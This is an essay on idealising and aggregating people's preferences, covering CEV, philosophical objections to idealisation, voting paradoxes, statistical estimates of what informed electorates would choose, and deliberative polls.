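Enoch raised this problem in a 2005 article, *Why Idealize?*. It makes sense to trust a watch more when it works and is read in good light, because those conditions help people get the time right. Philosophers who define what is good by the responses of idealised people usually cannot justify their chosen conditions this way, because they "think of the relevant response as constituting the relevant normative fact" (quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion). Enoch asks what makes these conditions ideal if there is no independent fact for the response to match.

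The passage bears directly on the table, although the person who quotes it there is unsure how relevant it is to CEV. Z's members have a fact wrong, so correcting it is an improvement by a standard independent of the designers. There is no such standard for longer argument unless some moral views are simply true. If some are, the designers should choose the idealisation that most reliably leads to them, but then the truth of those views justifies the result, and people's wishes are only a means of finding them.

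A narrower defence of idealisation is that it corrects people's mistakes about what their options involve. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her, because the marriage would not be the one she has in mind. This is a good reason to correct her mistake, but it gives much less support to changing what she cares about.

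Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that even a standard of full information is "unworkable". To compare possible lives, an informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. If it lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how it experienced the later ones. After a hundred lives of travel and wealth, it could not find out how a village feels to someone who has never left it. If it instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all its memories at the end, it would have to judge between the lives in a state no human being has ever been in, and it is hard to say why we should trust that judgement.

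Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. What people can appreciate depends on their temperament and abilities, so a person would need a very different personality to appreciate every life. Her informed self might then have no more authority over her than a stranger. Sobel also worried that a nearly perfect adviser might find its original's life so limited that it would recommend death. To address this, a commenter on the Arbital page proposed giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time and resources.

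Shemmer would set the limit lower. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) discusses the theory that something is good for a person if her fully informed self would want her to want it. Shemmer argues that this self could reasonably want her to want only what its information could rationally lead her to want, so its advice depends on what it can reliably convey to her. This limit resembles Yudkowsky's short distance, and it would allow for Z's case, since someone could explain Z's mistake in an afternoon. It would probably rule out the fourth row of the table, because nobody can convey decades of an imagined upbringing to people who never had it.

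Carlsmith takes full information more literally and concludes that a fully informed version of himself would need a brain about the size of a galaxy. He imagines this version recommending a universe of intricate flashing machinery over a field of happy puppies, for reasons he cannot follow. He doesn't know whether it has seen something precious or gone astray. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards, so a designer who decides whether the idealised self reads it has to side with one of these judgements.

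### Improvement by people's own standards

A natural reply is that people already have standards for improving themselves, and the designers only need to apply them. Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred, so removing it follows his idea of a better Fred, not a programmer's. This is the most democratic answer because each person would have some say over what counts as their better self.

Suppose the hundred people vote on how far the idealisation should go. X wants to stop at the facts, Y wants longer argument as well, and Z wants all three improvements. The middle option beats the facts alone by 60 to 40 and the full set by 75 to 25, so the designers adopt it, and the measure passes. These are real votes, so the procedure is not circular. But the voters have to choose without knowing whether the measure passes under each option. If they had seen the table, the 65 who wanted the measure would have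 voted for the row in which it passes, and the extrapolation would have added nothing to the original vote.

The voters may also be wrong about which improvements they should want. Asking which idealisation they would choose if they had already been idealised is circular. Yudkowsky's example is the nonsense word *flongy*. Nobody can find out what it means by asking how they would define it if they were flongier. He proposes starting with improvements that are easier to define, such as knowing more. The slightly improved person chooses a definition of wisdom, the designers apply it, and the resulting person chooses again, until the definition stops changing.

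This avoids the circle, but it doesn't guarantee a single stopping point. Suppose people who have only learned the facts would want no further improvement, those who have also heard the arguments would be glad they did, and those who have grown up together would not want to go back. Each idealisation then has the approval of the people it produces, and the process will settle on whichever one it reaches first. Carlsmith points out that this kind of approval is easy to produce; sufficiently thorough brainwashing would leave its victims grateful for it.

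He also questions why people's views about their own improvement should outrank their other wishes. Fred wants Steve dead, but he also wants not to hate anyone, and both desires are his own. If giving up hatred turned out to mean giving up something he loved, he might reasonably decide to keep his hatred.

Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory definitions of extrapolation may lead to different end points, each of them best by its own criteria. His response is "okay. Whatever", provided the future is a good place to live. He says small things have large effects anyway, and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change humankind's destiny. But a bird wants nothing from people, and they reasonably treat a choice by someone with interests of their own differently from an accident, even if the effects are equally large.

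Carlsmith's own solution is to treat idealised selves as advisers whose advice people may take or leave. Advisers can be useful even when they disagree. In the table, X and Y change sides depending on the idealisation, but Z, which supports the measure in the actual vote, opposes it under every idealisation. The designers can therefore tell Z's members that they would change their minds under any of these idealisations, and leave the rest of the argument to the voters.

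### Whether reflection would make people agree

The choice of idealisation would matter much less if every reasonable one led people to the same values. Yudkowsky expected a good deal of agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, tend to reinforce each other, while the wishes of people who hate each other cancel out.

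Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues against expecting people's values to converge. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both support curing diseases. With vastly better technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would see little value in that. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

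The authors compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same place in directions ten degrees apart will be less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same spot, so it does not rule out convergence, but it does show that agreement today is weak evidence of agreement after a million years of thought.

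They also don't think moral truth would solve the problem. If objective moral truths exist, people might learn them and find them too strange or demanding to act on. If none exist, there is little reason to expect people who start with different views to end up agreeing. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest total happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They argue that the process of reflection leaves similar questions open, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simple theories and how far to move from one's present views.

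People might also decline to follow their better-informed selves. In Forethought's example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special treatment. Most people would buy the present anyway. An extrapolator that spent the money elsewhere would be following a conclusion the buyer had foreseen and rejected.

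The essay's standard is demanding, however, because it requires most people to agree closely enough to bring about a future that achieves most of its possible value. CEV needs much less agreement if it serves only as emergency first aid. People who would never agree on the best use of a galaxy could still agree that they don't want to be killed. Arbital makes the same distinction: a machine should protect people from extinction but not choose their pizza toppings. The doubts about convergence therefore count most against ambitious uses of extrapolation, in which a machine would go beyond rescue and choose what humankind becomes.

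Technology may increase disagreement by letting people redesign themselves. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, one participant concludes that future humans will be very different from people today, given the prospect of strong self-modification, altered descendants and evolutionary selection of beliefs, and so expects the future to be neither good nor bad on average. MacAskill is somewhat more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, if humankind survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. He is hopeful partly because people who still disagree could compromise. For example, most of humankind could get the Milky Way and a utilitarian minority could get the other reachable galaxies.

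### Adding up the wishes

If improved people still disagree, the designers need a rule for combining their wishes. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person may always get their way.

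Well-informed people can also have conflicting rankings, so extrapolation does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the hundred voters know the facts and can also choose an amended version of the measure.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (40) | Measure | Amended version | No change |
| Z (25) | Amended version | No change | Measure |
| Y (35) | No change | Measure | Amended version |

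The measure beats the amended version by 75 to 25, the amended version beats no change by 65 to 35, and no change beats the measure by 60 to 40. If the machine compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third option always wins, so a programmer who chose the order of comparison would also determine the outcome.

Arrow's theorem leaves room for a collective will, although people sometimes take it to show that one is impossible. It does not apply when there are only two options, as in the original vote. Majority voting also works well if the idealisation makes people's rankings similar enough, for instance if everyone ranks the options by distance from their own favourite point on a single scale. CEV avoids the theorem in two other ways, since it counts how strongly people feel and may return no answer. But to count strength, somebody also has to choose a scale for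 comparing different people's feelings.

The order of extrapolating and combining can also decide the result. A commenter on *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, suggests combining people's volitions before extrapolating them, because the further people develop separately, the harder it becomes to make them cohere. Suppose the measure would build homes on open land with borrowed money. Given the facts, it makes sense only to someone who puts housing before open land and is willing to borrow. X accepts both principles, Z only the first and Y only the second. If the machine extrapolates each person and then counts their votes, the measure fails by 40 to 60. If it first combines their principles by majority, housing wins by 65 to 35 and borrowing by 75 to 25, so the group accepts both and the measure passes.

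A voting rule can be consistent and still produce terrible results. Thomas Cederborg describes a majority of 51 per cent who agree about everything and want the machine to hurt the other 49 per cent. Because the majority agree, their votes never produce a cycle, and Arrow's problem does not arise. Any rule that adopts whatever beats every alternative in a majority vote will give them what they want, however little they care about it. A rule that also counted how strongly people cared would protect the minority if its members cared at least 1.05 times as much as the majority, as people facing torture presumably would, but it would fail if the majority enjoyed cruelty intensely enough.

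Bargaining is another option. Nick Bostrom designed his parliamentary model for people unsure between moral theories. Each view has delegates, who can give way on some questions to win on others. Much then depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Cederborg objects to letting a random dictator decide, and a simple example supports the objection. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary member, getting nothing is worth 0, and a hell is worth −100. If 1 per cent of members are spoilers who sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and any other dictator would create the good future, then the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary member. She would be slightly better off giving the spoilers every resource in the universe in return for a promise not to harm her.

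More generally, if spoilers make up a share *p* of the parliament and a hell is *h* times as bad as the good future is good, the fallback is worth 1 − *p*(1 + *h*) times as much as the good future. If *h* is 100, spoilers could demand about a tenth of the future if they were one in a thousand members, and about half if they were one in two hundred. They would not be bluffing, because they would use the power if they got it. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could not reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. A fallback that left the world as it was would remove the spoilers' threat, but it would strengthen anyone content with the present, who could refuse every deal without losing anything.

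### Whose wishes to include

Ordinary democracies face a version of this question, which political theorists call the boundary problem. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, presents the two usual answers. One gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the other to everyone subject to the resulting laws. Neither answer can come from a vote, because someone must first decide who may vote. Robert Goodin's chapter quotes Frederick Whelan's admission that democratic outcomes partly depend on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs to the community. Extrapolation is no worse than democracy here, although a superintelligent machine would affect far more beings than any parliament does.

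Arbital, which would count all living people equally, gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, humankind's extrapolated volitions can provide for their welfare or their later inclusion. Second, their extrapolated wishes might be horrible, for example a desire to rule over other suffering animals. Third, the project doesn't need animals' agreement. Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors, so its case for including all of humankind and no other species rests mostly on the third.

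Some writers on animal ethics compare extrapolating only humans with extrapolating only men. The improved men might treat women well, but few people would accept the arrangement on that hope alone. The history of the franchise also gives reason to doubt that people who have the vote will later extend it to others. Goodin notes that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 then wanted to preserve institutions they had previously attacked. But including animals equally is alarming because there are so many of them. Farms slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year, nearly nine for every living person. With equal votes, animals could decide any question on which the designers had guessed their wishes wrongly.

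Arbital excludes the dead for a similar reason: they cannot withdraw support. This applies even to the mathematician I. J. Good, who contributed to the project's ideas, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who might deserve a say. A large majority of the living can still decide to include them. By common demographic estimates, more than 100 billion people have died. If each of them had a vote, the living would have well under a tenth of the votes and would live under laws that suited the improved selves of the dead.

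The reader who objected to equal weights on the Arbital page listed several alternatives. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, Bob for every creature that anyone can plausibly extrapolate, and Dennis for every human who has ever lived. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The reader thought none of these stood out clearly enough to settle the argument. Even a dictator who wanted to be fair would face the problem, because people could justly object both to dividing the world's resources equally and to leaving them where they are.

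Equal weight for the living has the advantage over its rivals of extending a principle most democracies already apply to adults. But it also includes infants, whose votes would depend on the upbringing the designers imagined for them. Children under five make up roughly 8 per cent of humankind. If one imagined upbringing made them all vote the same way, it could decide any question on which the margin among everyone else was less than 8 percentage points. Designers could reduce this power by extrapolating each child under many upbringings, but they would still have to decide how likely each one was.

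Future people raise a harder problem, because decisions made now affect which of them will exist. Gustaf Arrhenius, in another chapter of the volume Bowman edited, suggests representing them by "guardian angels" who vote in their interests. He finds that some versions of the rule that everyone affected should have a say then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Designers who gave future people votes on those terms would be adopting a highly disputed ethical theory before extrapolating anyone.

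## Statistical estimates of what informed electorates would choose

An idealisation that changes only what people know requires its designer to invent much less than one that gives them an imaginary upbringing. Political scientists have estimated the results of such an idealisation from survey data since the 1990s, without trying to model anybody's mind. They compare well-informed people with badly informed people who are otherwise similar, and assume that the badly informed would think like the well-informed if they knew as much. An enlightened preference is a statistical estimate of the opinion a person would hold if better informed.

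Political theorists have used the same phrase for a more demanding standard. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus 2003) quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including hindsight from living out every option. Sobel doubted that anyone could have such knowledge. The statistical version requires only that some people know more than others.

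### Raising everyone's score

The researcher needs an opinion from each respondent, a score on a test of political knowledge, and personal details such as age, income and religion. The method then has four steps:

1. Fit an equation that predicts opinion from knowledge, personal traits and their interactions, which allow knowledge to affect different kinds of people differently.
2. Set everyone's knowledge to the top score and leave their traits alone.
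3. Use the equation to predict each person's opinion again.
4. Average the predictions.

For a yes-or-no question with a single trait, the equation is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bK* + *cT* + *d*(*K* × *T*)

Here *p* is the probability that a person supports the measure, *K* is their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and *T* is 1 if they have the trait and 0 otherwise. The left side is the log odds of support, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. On the right, *a* is the log odds for an uninformed person without the trait, *b* is the effect of knowledge on people without the trait, *c* is the effect of the trait on uninformed people, and *d* is the extra effect of knowledge on people with the trait. Real models include many traits.

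Setting *K* to 1 gives each person's enlightened probability, *p\**:

ln(*p\** / (1 − *p\**)) = *a* + *b* + (*c* + *d*)*T*

The electorate's estimated informed support for the measure is the average of *p\** over all its members. Researchers call the gap between this average and actual support the information effect.

Suppose the hundred voters are again voting on the measure to build homes on open land with borrowed money. A statistician cannot tell which voters belong to blocs X, Y and Z, but knows who owns a home (*T* = 1), who rents (*T* = 0) and who passed a test about the measure.

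| Group | Support among the informed | Support among the uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 renters | 10 of 20 (50%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| 40 owners | 5 of 20 (25%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

In all, 65 people support the measure. The equation fits these figures with *a* = 2.20, *b* = −2.20, *c* = −1.35 and *d* = 0.25. When *K* is 1, the log odds of support are 0 for a renter, or a 50 per cent chance, and −1.10 for an owner, or 25 per cent. Expected support is therefore 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.25 = 40, and the measure fails by 40 to 60.

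This matches the extrapolated count from the original example, although the statistician never found out who belonged to Z. The method assigns every renter a 50 per cent chance of supporting the measure. It can therefore extrapolate an electorate's vote without establishing how any particular voter would have voted.

### How far opinion moves

Larry Bartels applied the method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in his 1996 article *Uninformed Votes*. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes the aim as finding out how closely people's actual votes matched the ones they would have cast if "fully informed". He used surveys from the American National Election Studies and measured knowledge by how well informed each respondent had seemed to the interviewer. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from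 the fully informed figure.

Many of these errors cancelled out, because some voters erred towards one candidate and some towards the other. But incumbents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have done with fully informed voters. This contradicts the idea that errors caused by ignorance are random and cancel out in a large electorate. Even so, all six winners would still have won if voters had been fully informed.

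Scott Althaus applied the method to policy opinions in a 1998 article, using surveys from 1988 and 1992, and again in a 2003 book. He measured knowledge with factual questions, such as which party controlled each house of Congress. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) cites the book's finding that full information would shift the average individual's opinion by 12.8 points and collective opinion by 6.5. The informed public would be less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. The changes do not all favour one party, which is some evidence that the method does more than reproduce the politics of educated people.

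A shift of 6.5 points can reverse a majority of up to about 56 to 44. Althaus found that correcting for ignorance quite often changed the majority or plurality view, and that it changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about governance. The hundred voters are an extreme case, because their information effect is 25 points, almost four times Althaus's average. In a real electorate, a majority of 65 to 35 would usually remain a majority after correcting for ignorance.

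Estimating what informed voters would choose seems to change election results less often than opinions on single issues. Ahlstrom-Vij also reports studies of Canadian elections by André Blais and colleagues, Swedish ones by Henrik Oscarsson and Danish ones by Kasper Hansen.

| Study | Elections simulated | Likely changes of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bartels | 6 in the United States | 0 |
| Blais and colleagues | 6 in Canada | 1 |
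| Oscarsson | 6 in Sweden | 2 |
| Hansen | 2 in Denmark | 0 |

That makes three changes in 20 elections, but the researchers used different measures and the total is too small to give a reliable rate. Changes may be more common where there are more parties, since knowledge can then move voters in several directions. Even when the same side wins, the balance within it can change greatly. In one of Hansen's Danish elections, making voters twice as informed would have left the same coalition in power but almost doubled the vote for the Conservatives.

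All of these simulations also hold the candidates and parties fixed. If politicians knew that a model would convert votes into informed votes, they would campaign to win those informed votes and might offer different policies. Ahlstrom-Vij reasonably concludes that the long-term effect could be larger than the studies suggest, but researchers cannot estimate its size from surveys of past elections.

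### A referendum with informed voters

Ahlstrom-Vij's own example is the 2016 referendum in which the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. His data come from the British Election Study, which interviewed 2,194 people in 2017, asked them six knowledge questions and recorded how they said they had voted. He dropped two questions because they were too easy, so a fully informed voter in his model is one who gets the top score on the other four.

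He ran three versions of the model, which differ in what they hold fixed about each person while raising that person's knowledge. Actual support for Remain in his sample was 49.4 per cent.

| What the model holds fixed | Informed support for Remain | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 55.7% | 6.3 |
| The same, plus party and union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 |
| The same, plus authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | 2.5 |

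Remain received 48.1 per cent of the real vote, so it needed a shift of just under 2 points to win. All three versions of the estimate show a large enough shift, as does a fourth that lets informed people abstain. But the margin could be thin, since a shift of 2.5 points would have given Remain only 50.6 per cent. For the middle version, sampling error alone implies a range of very roughly 2 to 8 points, based on the strength of the statistical link between knowledge and voting.

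Among everyone in the survey who reported a vote, 902 had chosen Remain and 893 Leave. Ahlstrom-Vij had to exclude 328 of them because their answers were incomplete, which turned a narrow Remain majority into a narrow Leave one before he adjusted for knowledge. His appendix lists only knowledge and the traits, so his equation seems to omit interactions between the two. If so, he assumes that knowledge moves every kind of voter towards Remain by the same amount in log odds, but different kinds of voter might react to the same facts in opposite ways.

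The more of a person's traits the model holds fixed, the less knowledge changes their vote, so the modeller faces the same problem as the designer who must choose an idealisation. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers not to hold authoritarian attitudes fixed, arguing that someone who became informed early in life might never have developed them. That is plausible, but the same could be true of party loyalty, which his main model holds fixed. He suggests averaging a range of reasonable models, which would reduce the influence of any one choice, though someone would still have to decide which models were reasonable.

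### Knowledge and what comes with it

These estimates depend on the assumption that informed people think what similar but uninformed people would think if they were informed. But political knowledge isn't distributed at random. People who follow politics may also be more trusting, more patient or more interested in abstract arguments, and any of these traits could affect their opinions.

Suppose this explains half the difference between informed and uninformed people in the housing example. Informed renters might be thriftier than other renters, for instance, and would have disliked the borrowing anyway. Learning the facts would then reduce support among uninformed renters from 90 to 70 per cent, rather than 50, and among uninformed owners from 70 to 47.5 per cent, rather than 25. With the 15 informed supporters, the total comes to 52.5 and the measure passes, even though the statistician's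 data would be the same in both cases.

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the information. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens combined ordinary survey analysis with such experiments. Randomly chosen Americans who were told that the crime rate had been falling became less supportive of spending more on prisons, and others who were told how little of the federal budget went to foreign aid became less supportive of cutting it. So learning facts does change political opinions, and informed people don't hold different views only because they differ in other ways.

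But Gilens also found that tests of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect of such specific facts, and that the facts had the most effect on people with the most general knowledge. This is a problem for the regression method, because the members of Z might be able to name every minister and still have the crucial fact about the measure wrong, and raising their score to the maximum would not correct that error. Ahlstrom-Vij replies to worries about the choice of questions by pointing out that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. That supports using a short quiz to rank people, but it does not show that the top scorers know what matters for a particular vote.

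Information had less effect in other experiments. James Kuklinski and colleagues reported in 2000 that Illinois residents who were given facts about welfare did not noticeably differ in their views on welfare policy from those who were given none. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported in 2019 that correcting Americans' overestimates of the number of immigrants did little to change their attitudes to immigration. The regression estimates of knowledge's effect could therefore be too high, because they include the effects of other traits, or too low, because a civics quiz doesn't cover the relevant facts. The direction of the error probably varies by issue.

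Althaus's defence against the experiments is that being informed also involves habits of thought and background knowledge, which take more than a couple of days to acquire. He may well be right, since someone who has followed trade policy for 20 years will understand a new fact about tariffs differently from someone who has just read a leaflet. But this makes his estimates very hard to test. If a short experiment fails to produce the predicted change, he can say it was too short, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to follow the news for decades.

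More knowledge may also make people more partisan. The political scientist John Zaller found that informed people are best at accepting messages that fit their ideology and rejecting the rest. Critics of rule by the knowledgeable add that informed people may reason worse about politics because they are better at defending what they already believe. Gibbons calls this the problem of epistocratic irrationality, but argues that a closer look at the psychological evidence shows it can be overcome. Ahlstrom-Vij sees nothing improper in the behaviour Zaller describes, because informed citizens are taking advice from specialists who share their values.

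He does not want the model to remove disagreements about who deserves what, because its predictions would then no longer be about the people who hold those views. This limit is sensible, and it makes the method far more modest than CEV. The equation covers only part of the first of Yudkowsky's four improvements, knowing more. Fred, who wants to kill Steve, could for example answer every quiz question correctly and still hate him.

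### Putting the estimate in place of the vote

Jason Brennan would let estimates like these decide elections. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he called the arrangement a "simulated oracle". Citizens would state which candidates and policies they supported, take a test of basic political knowledge and disclose their demographic details. A statistician would then calculate what a demographically identical but better-informed public would want, and the government would carry that out. Brennan defended the same arrangement as "enlightened preference voting" in *In defense of epistocracy* (2022).

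Brennan's argument starts from the competence principle, that anyone who exercises power over others must do so competently and in good faith. Choosing a religion or a job mainly concerns the person who chooses, but a vote imposes a choice on everyone else. Voters have little reason to become competent, because a single vote almost never decides an election. In Brennan's example, someone would study for an economics exam if passing earned them $10 million, but not if it earned them only a one-in-100-million chance of the money.

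Whoever writes the test could rig it, and American states did use literacy tests to stop black people from voting. Brennan's scheme excludes nobody, which removes the most direct form of that abuse. To deal with subtler bias, he has suggested using an existing exam, such as the one for American citizenship. *Epistocracy* (Illing, 2018) reports that he also suggested paying about 500 randomly selected citizens to take time off work, deliberate and write the test themselves. Brennan thinks they could do this even if many of them would fail it. He compares them to his ten-year-old son, who can say sensible things about what makes a good spouse but is not ready to choose one.

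This is a good answer about the test, but the result also depends on what the statistical model controls for. In Ahlstrom-Vij's example, holding authoritarian attitudes fixed halved the shift towards Remain, even though the test questions stayed the same. Five hundred citizens could debate what voters ought to know, but they would find it much harder to debate whether a regression should control for a predisposition, and the specialists who advised them on it would gain a good deal of power.

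Brennan also says that under this system nobody's vote counts for more than anyone else's, which is true between demographic groups but not within them. The 60 renters count as 60 people however few of them are informed, which is an advantage over giving extra votes to the educated. But in the housing example, if one more informed renter supports the measure, estimated support among all renters rises by a twentieth, or three votes. An informed owner's vote is worth two, and the votes of the 60 uninformed people are worth nothing, because the equation predicts informed opinion only from the people who passed.

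Some equations give some people's votes negative weight. Suppose three voters score 0, 0.5 and 1 on the test. A statistician finds the best-fitting straight line for their scores and votes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and uses it to predict support at the top score. The three votes then have weights of −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6 respectively, so the person who scored 0 makes the measure less likely to pass by voting for it. Anyone who understood this could fail the test on purpose and vote for the opposite of what they wanted.

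Ahlstrom-Vij denies that his version is rule by the knowledgeable, because everyone takes part and the model reveals what they really prefer. Someone might vote to cut immigration, believing this will help the economy, and later learn that it does the opposite. He argues that this person will regret their vote more than a stranger's vote for the same policy, because they have let themselves down by acting against what they really wanted. Perhaps so, but they regret it only after learning the facts and changing their mind. The model changes the result without informing voters, and someone who still believes in the policy would not regret voting for it. Berlin's warning about rulers who speak for people's "real" selves applies here too.

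Estlund worries about an unidentified bias. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name the bias, statisticians can add it to the model, and if they cannot, they are demanding a certainty that no electoral system provides. Ordinary elections also misrepresent people through low turnout, partisan boundaries and technical faults.

He is right that the mere possibility of error should not rule out a method, but the doubts about these models are more specific. A plausible amount of confounding can reverse the result, and adding a variable helps only if a survey has measured it. Other statisticians with the data and code could check the calculation, but not its main assumption. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues more broadly in Reason that the biggest weakness of rule by the informed may be that nobody knows enough to make it work well.

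Brennan accepts that any such system would face abuse. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2022), he predicts that enlightened preference voting will outperform democracy, but will work best where democracy works best and badly where trust is low. He is not very worried that people would reject it, because he thinks they tend to regard whatever system they are used to as legitimate, and he cites Russia and China as examples. This argument concerns perceived legitimacy, and his examples show that it proves little about normative legitimacy.

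The estimates can measure, with considerable uncertainty, the gap between what an electorate chose and what it might have chosen with more knowledge. A large gap is a reason to doubt that a vote served the voters' own aims, but it does not give anyone the right to make the estimated choice for them. Brennan's competence principle does not give anyone that right either, because even if incompetent voters have no claim to rule, it does not follow that the people who produce the estimates have one.

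The estimates are less controversial as advice. A public body could publish them before a referendum, along with the facts that seem to change people's minds. After the British vote, an estimate of 54.5 per cent for Remain might have been a reason to hold a second vote, as with the hundred voters.

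## Deliberative polls and the objection of blind deference

A deliberative poll relies less on assumption than the statistical estimates do, because its organisers question a random sample of the public, inform them, and then question them again. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988 and ran the first national deliberative poll in Britain in 1994. Deliberative polls are one kind of mini-public, in which randomly selected citizens study and discuss an issue before giving a judgement.

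### Asking twice

A typical poll has six steps:

1. A polling organisation draws a random sample, usually of a few hundred people, which should match the population in characteristics such as age, region and education.
2. Members of the sample answer a survey before they have studied the issue.
3. They receive a briefing that sets out the case for and against each proposal.
4. They meet, often for a long weekend, and talk in groups of about a dozen. Trained moderators stop anyone from taking over.
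5. The groups agree on questions and put them to experts and politicians who disagree with one another.
6. Participants answer the original survey again. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

Where possible, the organisers also give both surveys to a control group that does not deliberate. If support for a proposal falls by 20 points among the participants and by 3 among the controls, that week's news might explain 3 points of the participants' fall, but the event probably explains the other 17.

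Fishkin argues that if the first survey matches the opinions of the whole public, the second shows what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to deliberate. The second survey records what the participants actually think after deliberating, but the claim about everyone else is an extrapolation.

A deliberative poll avoids the main weakness of the statistical estimates because it compares people with their earlier selves, so existing differences in thrift or patience cannot explain why participants change their minds. However, people who accept an invitation to argue about politics for a weekend may differ from those who decline. The poll also changes several things at once, since participants learn facts, meet people unlike themselves and know that others will expect reasons from them. In Yudkowsky's terms, they both know more and have grown up together, though only over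 about three days, and the results do not show which of the two changed their minds.

### How far participants move

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for an event called America in One Room. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Opinion changed much less in a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions.

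These shifts suggest that learning about politics does not always make people more partisan, since members of each party turned against a proposal their own side had favoured. If participants had only learned to defend what they already believed, the gap between the parties would have grown.

The researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. In 2024 they reported that the participants differed significantly from the controls in how they intended to vote and how they voted, and they attributed this to greater political engagement. A weekend of discussion can therefore have lasting effects, though this does not show that participants kept their new opinions on immigration or savings bonds. If those opinions faded, the second survey may have recorded the mood of an unusual weekend, or the participants may have forgotten what they learned.

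A larger poll in 2021, on climate and energy, took place entirely online, with 962 participants and 671 controls. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals. Software moderated the groups, and Fishkin hopes this will eventually make it affordable for millions of people to deliberate.

Single issues can produce even clearer reversals. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering replacing its state pension with individual investment accounts. Support for the accounts among participants in a deliberative poll fell from 69 to 29 per cent. Fishkin attributes the fall to participants realising that they would bear the risk of bad investments themselves. The government did not privatise the system.

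In 1999, Australians were about to vote on becoming a republic with a president chosen by two thirds of Parliament. Goodin (2020) recounts in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that many participants in a deliberative poll before the vote initially opposed this "politician's republic" and wanted to elect the president directly. They changed their minds when they realised that only the big parties could afford a national campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party hack. By the end, nearly three quarters of the participants favoured the proposal. The public, which had the last word, rejected it by 55 to 45 per cent.

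### Filter and mirror

Anyone who thinks the Australian participants should have decided the matter has to explain why about 350 people could overrule several million. The philosopher Cristina Lafont does not think anyone can do so on democratic grounds. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont 2017) addresses proposals to let mini-publics make binding decisions without a referendum afterwards. These proposals are attractive because a mini-public seems to be both a filter, since deliberation removes ignorance and manipulation, and a mirror of the people, since its members are chosen at random. Lafont argues that neither feature can justify giving it power, and that the filtering stops the group from mirroring the people.

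If defenders of deliberative polls appeal to the filter and say that a mini-public should decide because it judges better, they have to show that a cross-section of citizens judges better than any other group. This is very unlikely to always be true. Experts usually know more than laypeople who have studied for a weekend. Adding some foreigners might bring in useful perspectives, and excluding citizens with a personal stake would make the group more impartial, as courts recognise when they select juries.

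The argument also seems to count against elections, in which people vote in secret and do not have to deliberate. If the uninformed public deserves no special hearing, a consistent defender would hand electoral decisions to mini-publics too. Lafont concludes that this defence amounts to rule by the better informed, though in a more egalitarian form than usual.

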